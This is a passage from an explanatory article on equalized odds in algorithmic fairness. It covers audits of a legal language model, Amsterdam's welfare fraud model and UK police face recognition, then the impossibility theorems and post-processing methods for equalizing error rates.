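Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias, but an ordinary bootstrap brings it back. Each resample is drawn from data that are already a sample, so sampling noise enters twice, and the resulting intervals can miss the true value far more often than they should. A "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both amounts of noise. In an analysis of the Adult data, differences between groups were significant with the uncorrected measures but not after the correction.

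### An audit of a legal language model

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, tested whether a change in training made a language model fairer. The model, LegalBERT, read cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicted which of ten articles the state had allegedly violated. The researchers trained one version normally and another with a penalty meant to reduce stereotypes, and then compared them on 1,000 cases. They reported the equalized odds difference for each article, with bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples:

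| Article | Groups | Normal training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (torture) | Ethnicity | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.15) | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.17) |
| 6 (fair trial) | Ethnicity | 0.46 (0.16 to 0.79) | 0.51 (0.19 to 0.76) |
| 8 (private life) | Gender | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.66) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.66) |

El Kacemi and colleagues concluded that the penalty made no detectable difference to the error-rate gaps. But the intervals are so wide that even a large change could go undetected. The lower limits above zero also don't prove that there was a gap, because the larger of two absolute gaps is almost never exactly zero in a resample.

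Comparing two separate intervals is also a weak way to look for a change. The two versions read the same cases, so a better method applies both versions to each resample of the cases and records the difference between their gaps. El Kacemi and colleagues did this for demographic parity. On Article 6, the ethnicity gap fell from 0.32 to 0.26 and the separate intervals overlapped, but the interval for the change was −0.10 to −0.02, which excludes zero. They then repeated the training with other random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), and the change was significant for only two of the five seeds. Resampling test cases can't reveal this variation, because it comes from the training.

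### Wrong outcomes

A false positive is a positive prediction that disagrees with the recorded outcome, and the record is sometimes wrong. Suppose investigators miss half the fraud in one group, and are equally likely to miss it whether or not the classifier flagged the person. The people they miss are recorded as honest, so the many whom the classifier correctly flagged count as false positives.

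| Records | FPR in A | FPR in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Half of B's fraud missing | 30% | 16.7% | 13.3 points |
| Half of A's fraud missing | 46.7% | 10% | 36.7 points |

In the second row, A's FPR stays at 30%. The records for B wrongly count 100 fraudsters as honest, and the classifier flagged 70 of them. B therefore appears to have 900 honest people, 150 of them flagged, so the measured FPR gap is a third smaller than the true one. The TPRs don't change, because investigators found a random half of the fraud.

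Bad records can also create a measured gap where none exists. Suppose the classifier had an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 70% in both groups. If half of A's fraud were missing from the records, A would appear to have 750 honest people, of whom the classifier flagged 225. A's measured FPR would then be 30%, compared with 10% in B.

ProPublica's COMPAS figures measure reoffending by arrests, so an offender whom the police never caught appears as someone who did not reoffend. If police were more likely to arrest Black offenders than white offenders for the same conduct, the white "non-reoffenders" would include more uncaught offenders. That would probably inflate the white false positive rate, so the true gap would be larger than the 21 points ProPublica measured.

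Sometimes the recorded outcome is accurate but measures the wrong thing. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) recounts that the algorithm predicted health care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had gone to Black patients than to white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who used high cost as the true outcome would have counted many sick Black patients as true negatives, and could have found equal error rates even though the algorithm was passing over those patients.

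### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender can observe repayment only by people it lends to, and a court can observe reoffending on release only by defendants it releases. The fraud agency has a similar problem if it inspects only the people it flags. It knows the true and false positives but can't tell which of the 450 unflagged members of A, or the 780 in B, are fraudsters. It can therefore calculate precision but not the FPR or the FNR. If it assumed that everyone it hadn't inspected was honest, it would report an FPR of 25% in A and 9.3% in B, and an FNR of zero in both.

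Inspecting some unflagged people at random solves the problem, but a precise estimate requires many inspections. If the agency inspected 100 of B's unflagged members, it would expect to find about eight fraudsters, which implies about 60 among all 780. The estimate of B's FNR would be close to the correct 30%, but its 95% interval would run from roughly 14% to 41%.

Amsterdam faced this difficulty with a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, which the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists as "Smart Check." Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

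| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| FPR | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |

The city chose to equalize the last measure, which it called the false positive share. This measure has the practical advantage of requiring outcomes only for flagged applicants. But it equals the FPR multiplied by the share of the group that has done nothing wrong, so it also depends on the base rate. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were "investigation worthy," compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Because of this difference, the 18-point gap in FPR becomes a 4-point gap in the false positive share.

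The labels, which came from past investigations, were also doubtful. The city admitted that staff had applied them subjectively. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's usual process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city then gave some training cases more weight and others less, which removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western nationalities. But in a live pilot from June to August 2023, Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men. The city shelved the model that November. Lighthouse Reports gives no confidence intervals for the reversal,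 so chance may account for some of it.

### Counterfactual equalized odds

Decisions can change outcomes as well as hide them. Suppose a classifier screens 200 people, and a program offers support to those it flags as likely to reoffend. Without support, 100 of the 200 would reoffend. The classifier flags 80 of these, along with 10 of the 100 who would not. If support prevents half of the 80 from reoffending, those 40 people count as false positives. The measured FPR is then 50 out of 140, or 36%, although the classifier wrongly flagged only 10% of the people who needed no support. If the support worked for one group and not for another, the groups would have different measured FPRs even if the classifier predicted equally well for both.

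Researchers including Alan Mishler, Edward Kennedy and Alexandra Chouldechova have developed a version of equalized odds that addresses this. It replaces the observed outcome Y with Y⁰, the outcome a person would have had without the intervention:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For bail, the relevant outcome is what a defendant would have done if released. Nobody observes this for defendants in jail, so analysts estimate it from released defendants with similar records. The estimate depends on two main assumptions. First, the data must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. This fails if, for example, judges detained people because of threats that never entered the file. Second, every kind of defendant must have had some chance of release, since otherwise there is nobody to compare them with. Errors in the outcome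 labels also affect the estimate. If arrests are used as the record of crime, the method estimates who would have been arrested, which can differ from who would have committed a crime.

### Missing or guessed groups

Many organizations don't record race or other protected attributes, so auditors guess them from names, addresses or text. Random mistakes in these guesses make the groups look more alike. In the fraud example, if an auditor assigned a random 20% of each group to the other, the measured FPRs would be 24.3% and 12.7%. The FPR gap would shrink from 20 points to 11.6, and the TPR gap from 10 points to about 5.

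In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) studied what happens when someone corrects a classifier using data with unreliable group labels. They examined the method of Hardt and colleagues, which randomly changes some of a classifier's decisions, with different probabilities in each group, until the groups' error rates match. They assumed that the labels used to choose those probabilities were unreliable but that the labels used to apply them to new people were correct.

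They proved that the correction can't make either error-rate gap larger if two conditions hold. The first is that, among people with the same true outcome and true group, mistakes about the group are unrelated to the classifier's prediction. The second is that, for each true outcome, the two groups' mislabeling rates add up to no more than 100% and each is below 100%. If the sum is below 100%, the correction reduces any existing gap. It generally doesn't eliminate the gap, because the noisy group labels make the original classifier look fairer than it is, so the correction changes too little.

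If either condition fails, the correction can make a gap worse. The first condition is harder to trust. Awasthi and colleagues think it plausible when an auditor guesses race from surnames and the classifier predicts creditworthiness from income. It is less plausible when the auditor guesses race from a neighborhood and the classifier also uses the neighborhood, because the same information affects both the guess and the prediction.

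Guessed group labels can also fail to capture the group at all. El Kacemi and colleagues put a legal case in the "protected" gender group if its text contained any of 40 words, but the list included "he" and "man" as well as "she" and "woman," so 931 of the 1,000 test cases ended up in the protected group. Their gender gap is the difference between cases that mention gendered words and cases that don't, which is weak evidence of how the model treats women and men.

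### Thresholds and populations

Two British tests of police face recognition show how much an error-rate gap can depend on the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports on software that police use to search custody photographs for an unknown person. The laboratory recruited 401 people and searched for their faces among about 180,000 images. A false positive occurred when the software returned a match above the threshold for someone who wasn't in the database.

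| Threshold | FPR, Black | FPR, Asian | FPR, white | Black–white gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% | 39.4 points |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 21.3 points |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% | 5.5 points |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6 points |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives but created a gap in true positive rates. The software found 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of white and 86.9% of Black subjects who were in the database. At 0.80, the FPR was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a large difference that can't be seen in the averages by race.

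The laboratory made twelve main comparisons by sex, ethnicity and age without correcting for multiple testing. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.004. The p-values for the ethnic differences and for the difference between Black women and Black men are well below that threshold, but the p-value for the overall difference in FPR between women and men (0.025) is above it.

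Who is harmed by false matches also depends on whom the police search for. A false match harms a person in the database, usually from the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest numbers, using the same software, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%.

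Police run about 25,000 such searches a month, and the Home Office has bought a new algorithm, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the test. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

The second test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), concerned cameras that compare passersby with a watchlist. The 401 subjects each walked past the cameras about ten times. At a threshold of 55, the system produced only seven false alerts, from three people. The FPR was 0.54% for Black subjects and zero for white subjects, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging from the group averages, one Black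 woman accounted for five of the seven alerts. Repeated walks by the same person are not independent, so the laboratory calculated a rate for each person before averaging. For Black women, this gave a standard error of 0.83 percentage points, compared with about 0.37 if it had counted every walk separately.

The laboratory acknowledged that there were too few alerts to reveal a difference, yet it rated the system "equitable" at this threshold because the difference was not statistically significant. Under that rule, a smaller test is more likely to produce a favorable rating. At thresholds of 50 and below, where there were more false alerts, the difference was significant.

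Essex Police commissioned another test from the University of Cambridge, which found the system significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than others, Computer Weekly reported in March 2026. The force paused its use of the cameras, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The National Physical Laboratory also found the highest TPR among Black men, 94% compared with 86% for white men, but its result was not significant. The two tests don't necessarily conflict, since the same true gap can be significant in one sample and not in another.

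Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That claim is too broad, given the laboratory's results at thresholds of 50 and below. The force has chosen a threshold of 55.

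## Why can equal error rates conflict with other fairness criteria?

Some fairness criteria rule each other out, even with perfect data. A group's base rate, error rates and precision are all calculated from the same four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), so fixing some of these measures determines the others. When base rates differ, equalizing one measure across groups usually makes another unequal.

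### Error rates and precision

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the connection as an identity, with p as the base rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − FNR).

To derive it, count the false positives in a group of N people. The group has pN people whose true outcome is positive, and the classifier catches pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each person it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − precision)/precision others. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people whose true outcome is negative gives the FPR. Both groups in the fraud example fit:

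| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − precision)/precision | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 150/400 = 0.375 | 0.80 | 30% |
| Group B | 0.25 | 80/140 = 0.571 | 0.70 | 10% |

Suppose the agency gives B the same error rates as A, an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 20%. It then catches 160 of B's 200 fraudsters and flags 240 of the 800 honest people. B's precision falls from 63.6% to 40%, while A's stays at 72.7%. If the agency instead gives B the same precision and FNR as A, then by the identity, B's FPR must be 7.5%, a quarter of A's, because the odds of fraud in B are a quarter of the odds in A.

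Equal error rates and equal precision can coexist even when prediction is imperfect. If the agency flagged only people it had conclusive proof against, and missed 40% of the fraudsters in each group, its false positive rate would be zero and its precision 100% in both groups.

COMPAS scores had similar precision for Black and white defendants, but the two groups had different base rates, so some difference in error rates was unavoidable. ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates and Northpointe's finding of similar precision could therefore both be right. Chouldechova found roughly equal precision but unequal error rates at ProPublica's threshold and every higher one.

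The identity also shows how much of the FPR gap came from the base rates. These figures use ProPublica's counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| (1 − precision)/precision | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| FPR | 44.9% | 23.5% | 1.91 |

If precision and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, mainly because the score correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders. Northpointe was right that unequal base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but those base rates did not by themselves determine the error rates that ProPublica found.

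### Calibrated scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: each score matches the actual rate in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people whose true outcome is negative have the same average score in both groups.
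- Balance for the positive class: people whose true outcome is positive have the same average score in both groups.

Under the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. This holds for any scoring method, including those that use group membership, assign some scores at random, or rely on human judgment. The balance conditions are weaker than equalized odds for scores because they compare only averages.

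We can turn the fraud classifier into a calibrated score by giving each person the rate of fraud among people with the same group and label:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of flagged people | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| Score of unflagged people | 22.2% | 7.7% |
| Average score of honest people | 37.4% | 13.3% |
| Average score of fraudsters | 62.6% | 46.9% |

This score fails both balance conditions, and the proof shows why no imperfect score could meet them. Let x be the average score of honest people and y the average score of fraudsters, and suppose both are the same in each group. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of fraudsters, so

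- in A, 500x + 500y = 500, or x + y = 1;
- in B, 800x + 200y = 200, or 4x + y = 1.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every honest person must score 0% and every fraudster 100%, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, with many solutions. One gives everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three fairness conditions but doesn't help choose whom to inspect.

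### Keeping calibration and relaxing the error rates

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) asked in *On Fairness and Calibration* what remains possible if calibration must hold. They measured errors with the generalized rates, which use average scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. In the fraud example, the generalized FPR is 37.4% in A and 13.3% in B, and the generalized FNR is 37.4% in A and 53.1% in B.

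For a calibrated score, a group's generalized FNR equals (1 − p)/p times its generalized FPR, where p is the group's base rate. The FNR equals the FPR in A and is four times the FPR in B, so the two groups can have the same FPR and the same FNR only if both rates are zero.

Instead of requiring both the FPR and the FNR to be equal across groups, Pleiss and colleagues required equality on a single error measure, which can be the FPR, the FNR or a weighted sum of both. If the score can't be improved for the group with the higher error, the groups can be matched only by making the score worse for the other group. Their method picks some of that other group's members at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. This keeps the score calibrated, and no other calibrated score that meets the constraint has lower error rates. The method works only if the higher error is no greater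 than the error from giving everyone in the other group that group's base rate.

The fraud example fails this test for each error rate taken alone. Giving everyone in B a score of 20% would raise B's generalized FPR only to 20%, still well below A's 37.4%. Giving everyone in A a score of 50% would raise A's generalized FNR only to 50%, still below B's 53.1%. The agency could equalize the sum of the two rates by withholding the scores of about 25% of B. But the FPR gap would shrink only from 24.1 to 22.4 percentage points, while the FNR gap would grow from 15.8 to 22.4.

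When Pleiss and colleagues equalized the generalized FNR of women and men in income predictions, the FPR gap widened. For heart disease, the groups' weighted costs were already similar, so little had to change. For COMPAS, equalizing the FPR was infeasible for the same reason as in the fraud example. Pleiss and colleagues also proved that a calibrated score can't meet two different equal-cost constraints unless it is perfect or base rates are equal, and suggested that practitioners may do better to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

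That choice is less stark if only the final decisions must have equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found that a cutoff on a calibrated score can produce a given set of decisions exactly when, in each group, the share of flagged people with the positive outcome is at least the cutoff and the share of unflagged people with that outcome is below it.

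The version of the fraud classifier with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 20% in both groups meets this condition:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud among flagged people | 72.7% | 40.0% |
| Fraud among unflagged people | 22.2% | 6.7% |

If the agency uses these four percentages as scores and flags everyone who scores at least 30%, its scores are calibrated and its decisions satisfy equalized odds. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem because honest people's scores still average 37.4% in A and 16.7% in B, and with Chouldechova's because precision is unequal. But it shows that the common summary of these theorems, that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible, is too broad.

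### Equalized odds and demographic parity

If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, only the difference in base rates contributes to the demographic parity gap:

gap in positive predictions = (difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. In the second case, the agency flags honest people at the same rate as fraudsters, so a flag provides no information about fraud.

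*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, published in January 2026 by researchers at the Dutch justice ministry, arrives at this condition and illustrates it with a bank that preselects mortgage applicants, where 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers would repay on time.

| | TPR, experienced | TPR, young | FPR, experienced | FPR, young | Selected, experienced | Selected, young |
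|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Equalized odds only | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 43% | 34% |
| Demographic parity only | 70% | 70% | 10% | 25.6% | 30% | 30% |

Only the first row meets both criteria, and the bank could get that result by drawing lots. The researchers object to Dutch guidance on risk profiling that recommends checking demographic parity but doesn't explicitly mention error rates. The third row would pass an audit that followed this guidance, even though the bank in that row selects unsuitable young applicants two and a half times as often as unsuitable experienced ones.

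Equalized odds still limits the gap in positive predictions. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, pointed out that TPR − FPR lies between 0 and 1 for any classifier that is better than chance but imperfect. The gap in predictions must therefore be smaller than the gap in base rates. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30% in both groups, the agency would flag 55% of A and 40% of B. That 15-point gap is half the 30-point gap in base rates and less than half the original classifier's 33-point gap. However, equalized odds doesn't always narrow a classifier's existing gap, which may already be smaller than the new one.

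An imperfect classifier whose predictions reproduce the full gap in base rates between groups must violate equalized odds. A model that McNamara trained on ProPublica's data came close to reproducing this gap. Its average predicted risk was 55.2% for Black defendants and 40.7% for others, and the actual reoffending rates were 54.1% and 39.9%. But among people who did not reoffend, its average predicted risk was still higher for Black defendants (47.8%) than for others (36.2%), which violates equalized odds. McNamara describes this as a form of stereotyping, which harms people who don't fit their group's pattern.

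TPR − FPR also limits accuracy. Smola and Smola proved that if a classifier satisfies equalized odds and base rates differ, then

error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − gap in positive predictions / difference in base rates),

where p is now the base rate in the whole population and the gap and difference are absolute values. The reason is that the error is p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR, which is at least min(p, 1 − p) × (FNR + FPR), and FNR + FPR equals 1 − (TPR − FPR).

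In the fraud example, p is 35%, so with a 15-point gap in flags the error must be at least 17.5%. The version with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 20% has an error of 26.5%, which is 9 points above the minimum. An agency that caught half the fraudsters in each group and flagged no honest people would reach the minimum exactly. Reducing the gap to 5 points while keeping equalized odds would raise the minimum to 29.2%. With no gap, the minimum is 35%, the error rate of an agency that flags nobody.

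Demographic parity conflicts even more directly with calibration. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different average scores.

### No finite checklist is enough

These theorems each concern particular criteria, but Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness. In their main theorem, a criterion compares the average of some function of people's features between two groups. For demographic parity, the function equals 1 for people the classifier flags and 0 for everyone else. If the groups' features have different distributions, a model that satisfies any finite number of these criteria always violates another one.

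The proof represents the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction. If a model passes every test on the list, the arrow is at right angles to every direction tested, but a test along the arrow itself would still detect the difference. The same argument applies to error rates if we compare only people with the same true outcome. For example, an auditor who finds equal error rates at one threshold on a score can't rule out unequal error rates at another.

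Unlike the earlier theorems, this one doesn't depend on base rates, but it uses a demanding idea of fairness, because a model passes every possible test only if the groups' features have the same distribution. Two groups may differ in age or working hours without anyone being treated unfairly, and Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a remaining difference matters depends on the decision. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a passed audit as proof of fairness, but it doesn't show that the model harms anyone.

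Longer lists of criteria can still detect most of the difference between the groups. Smola and Smola found that detecting 90% of the squared distance between the groups took 2 criteria for COMPAS, 12 for Adult and 30 for a dataset of Californian incomes. However, these criteria were mathematically chosen combinations of features, not the familiar measures an auditor would normally check.

### How much the conflicts matter in practice

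Few organizations need exactly equal rates. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argued that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They calculated which combinations of FPR, FNR and precision keep the differences between groups within a chosen tolerance, then searched five real datasets for models that meet this standard. They found many, even when base rates differed moderately, and often more when the organization could select only a few people.

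The fraud example suggests why selecting fewer people helps. Suppose the agency can inspect only 168 of the 2,000 people, and a stricter classifier gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters flagged | 100 of 500 | 40 of 200 |
| Honest people flagged | 20 of 500 | 8 of 800 |
| FNR | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| FPR | 4% | 1% |

The two groups have equal FNRs and equal precision, and their FPRs differ by only 3 points, although their base rates still differ by 30 points. But an honest member of A is four times as likely to be flagged as an honest member of B. At these base rates, the ratio is four by Chouldechova's identity whenever precision and FNR are equal across groups, however few people the agency flags. Bell and colleagues' result therefore depends on measuring unfairness by gaps instead of ratios. The classifier also misses most of the fraud,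 so it isn't a good classifier even though it meets several fairness criteria.

Bell and colleagues also considered equal accuracy in place of equal precision. They described equal accuracy and equal error rates as incompatible unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. But their formula allows another exception, because if the FPR and FNR are both 20% in every group, accuracy is 80% in every group, whatever the base rates.

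Tolerances help less with calibrated scores. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can approximately meet their three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal, and Smola and Smola give an explicit limit. If the score is calibrated and each balance condition holds to within 5 percentage points, the generalized FPR and FNR in each group add up to at most 5 percentage points divided by the difference in base rates. In the fraud example, this limit is 17%, but the two rates now add up to 75% in group A and 66% in group B, so the agency would need a far more accurate score.

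Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put the trade-off in a single equation. It applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(A | fraud) − P(A | no fraud)].

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences in average score between people in A and B with the same true outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences in fraud rates between people in A and B with the same score. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the "total unfairness budget." For the fraud example, we can give everyone with the same label the same score, equal to the rate of fraud among them:

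| | Original classifier | A's error rates in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.150 | 0.176 |
| Imbalance | 0.022 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| Total | 0.050 | 0.058 |

Equalizing the error rates this way eliminates the imbalance but more than doubles the miscalibration, and the total rises because the score is less accurate. In experiments on benchmark datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that many fairness methods mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another, and that those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total. They conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, since a more accurate score has a smaller total. This is not true of each part, so a more accurate score can still have a larger error-rate gap. Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they do in the average odds difference. For numerical outcomes, Elzayn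 and Goldin found cases where an imperfect prediction meets both kinds of criteria even though the groups have different averages.

All of these results take base rates as given, but people may change their behavior in response to a classifier. For instance, fewer people may commit fraud if an agency inspects more of them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models such responses and proves that a classifier can then achieve both equal error rates and equal precision, even when the groups face different costs and the decision-maker has different information about them. Chouldechova's identity implies that an imperfect classifier that makes both true and false positives can meet both criteria only if the groups end up with equal base rates. The proof shows that suitable rules exist in the model, but an agency would still need to know how each group responds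 to inspections to find one.

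## How can a classifier be made to satisfy equalized odds?

An organization can equalize a classifier's error rates by changing the classifier's decisions after training, training it differently, or altering the training data. Changing the decisions, called post-processing, is the simplest option. Hardt and colleagues published the standard method alongside their definition of equalized odds. It uses only each person's group and prediction, so an organization can apply it to a model it bought and can't retrain.

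### Changing yes-or-no decisions

If the fraud agency has only the classifier's flags, it can't tell one flagged member of a group from another. All it can do is clear some flagged people at random and flag some unflagged people at random. Four simple policies mark the limits of what this can achieve:

| Policy | FPR and TPR in A | FPR and TPR in B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
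| Keep the classifier's flags | 30%, 80% | 10%, 70% |
| Flag everybody | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Reverse every flag | 70%, 20% | 90%, 30% |

On a graph of TPR against FPR, each group's four points are the corners of a quadrilateral. The agency can reach any point inside it by mixing the policies at random. For example, clearing a random half of A's flagged people moves A halfway to the "flag nobody" corner, giving it an FPR of 15% and a TPR of 40%.

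Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both quadrilaterals. The best candidates are on the upper left boundary of the overlap, where no other shared point has both a lower FPR and a higher TPR. Two edges cross on this boundary. A's edge between flagging nobody and keeping the flags is TPR = (8/3) × FPR, and B's edge between keeping the flags and flagging everybody is TPR = 2/3 + (1/3) × FPR. They meet at an FPR of 2/7 (28.6%) and a TPR of 16/21 (76.2%).

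To satisfy equalized odds, the agency clears 1 in 21 of group A's flagged people at random and flags 13 in 63 of group B's unflagged people at random.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 30% | 28.6% | 10% | 28.6% |
| TPR | 80% | 76.2% | 70% | 76.2% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 73.8% | 86% | 72.4% |

Overall accuracy falls from 80.5% to 73.1%. Most of the loss is in B, where the agency flags about 161 more people but catches only 12 more fraudsters. Honest members of A gain very little, so the method equalizes the FPRs mainly by raising B's, which is both a moral and a practical objection to it.

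### The linear program

A computer can find the best point by solving a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of some variables while keeping other weighted sums within fixed limits. Let a₁ be the probability that the agency flags a member of A whom the classifier flagged, and a₀ the probability that it flags one whom the classifier did not. Let b₁ and b₀ be the same probabilities for B. The expected number of errors is

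700 − 250a₁ + 250a₀ − 60b₁ + 660b₀.

If the agency flags nobody, it makes 700 errors by missing every fraudster. The classifier's flags in A cover 400 fraudsters and 150 honest people, so keeping all of them removes 250 errors. The other coefficients come from the same kind of count. The program minimizes the total subject to two equalities, with all four probabilities between 0 and 1:

- Equal FPRs: 0.3a₁ + 0.7a₀ = 0.1b₁ + 0.9b₀
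- Equal TPRs: 0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀ = 0.7b₁ + 0.3b₀

The solution is a₁ = 20/21, a₀ = 0, b₁ = 1 and b₀ = 13/63, which gives about 538 errors instead of the original 390. Awasthi and colleagues point out that a problem can have several equally good solutions when exactly half of all outcomes are positive, so two programs could change different people's decisions and both be optimal.

The agency can also weight the two kinds of error differently, but the rule with the lowest weighted total may then be useless. If a needless inspection counts more than about 1.4 times as much as a missed fraudster, the best way to equalize both error rates from these flags is to inspect nobody. If a missed fraudster counts more than about 5.6 times as much as a needless inspection, the best way is to inspect everybody.

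Requiring equal FPRs lowers accuracy more than requiring equal TPRs. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs, which the agency can achieve by clearing one in eight of the people flagged in A and leaving decisions for B unchanged. Accuracy is then 78.9%. Requiring only equal FPRs lowers accuracy to 73.2%, almost as large a loss as under full equalized odds, because the most accurate way to equalize FPRs is to raise B's to 30%.

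### Choosing thresholds on a score

A score gives the agency more to work with, because it can distinguish between strong and weak cases. Suppose the fraud flags come from a score between 0 and 100 with a threshold of 50, and that other thresholds would give these rates:

| Group | Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20% | 70% |
| A | 50 | 30% | 80% |
| B | 80 | 5% | 55% |
| B | 50 | 10% | 70% |
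| B | 20 | 50% | 100% |

For equal opportunity, the agency can use a threshold of 60 in A and 50 in B, which gives a TPR of 70% in both without randomizing any decisions. In this example, accuracy stays at 80.5%. If a score is fine-grained enough for its ROC curves to be continuous, lowering the threshold takes the TPR through every value from 0% to 100%, so each group has a threshold for any TPR the agency chooses. A score with only a few levels would skip some values, and the agency might then need to randomize some decisions to match the TPRs exactly.

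Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because the false positive rates are still 20% and 10%. One threshold per group can match both the true and false positive rates only where the groups' ROC curves meet. The curves may meet only at the ends, where the agency flags everybody or nobody, and a crossing elsewhere may be a poor compromise between false positives and missed fraud.

Hardt and colleagues solve this with randomized thresholds. If the agency picks one of two thresholds at random for each person in a group, the group's rates fall on the straight line between those thresholds' points on its ROC curve. By varying the thresholds and the probabilities, the agency can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal, where flags are no better than chance. Both groups can reach the points where their two areas overlap.

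Here, A can stay at its threshold of 60, with an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 70%. B's curve passes above that point, but the agency can reach it by using a threshold of 80 for two-thirds of B and 20 for the other third:

- FPR = (2/3) × 5% + (1/3) × 50% = 20%
- TPR = (2/3) × 55% + (1/3) × 100% = 70%

The agency flags everyone in B who scores above 80, nobody who scores below 20, and a random third of those in between. Accuracy is 76.5%, compared with 73.1% when the agency had only the flags.

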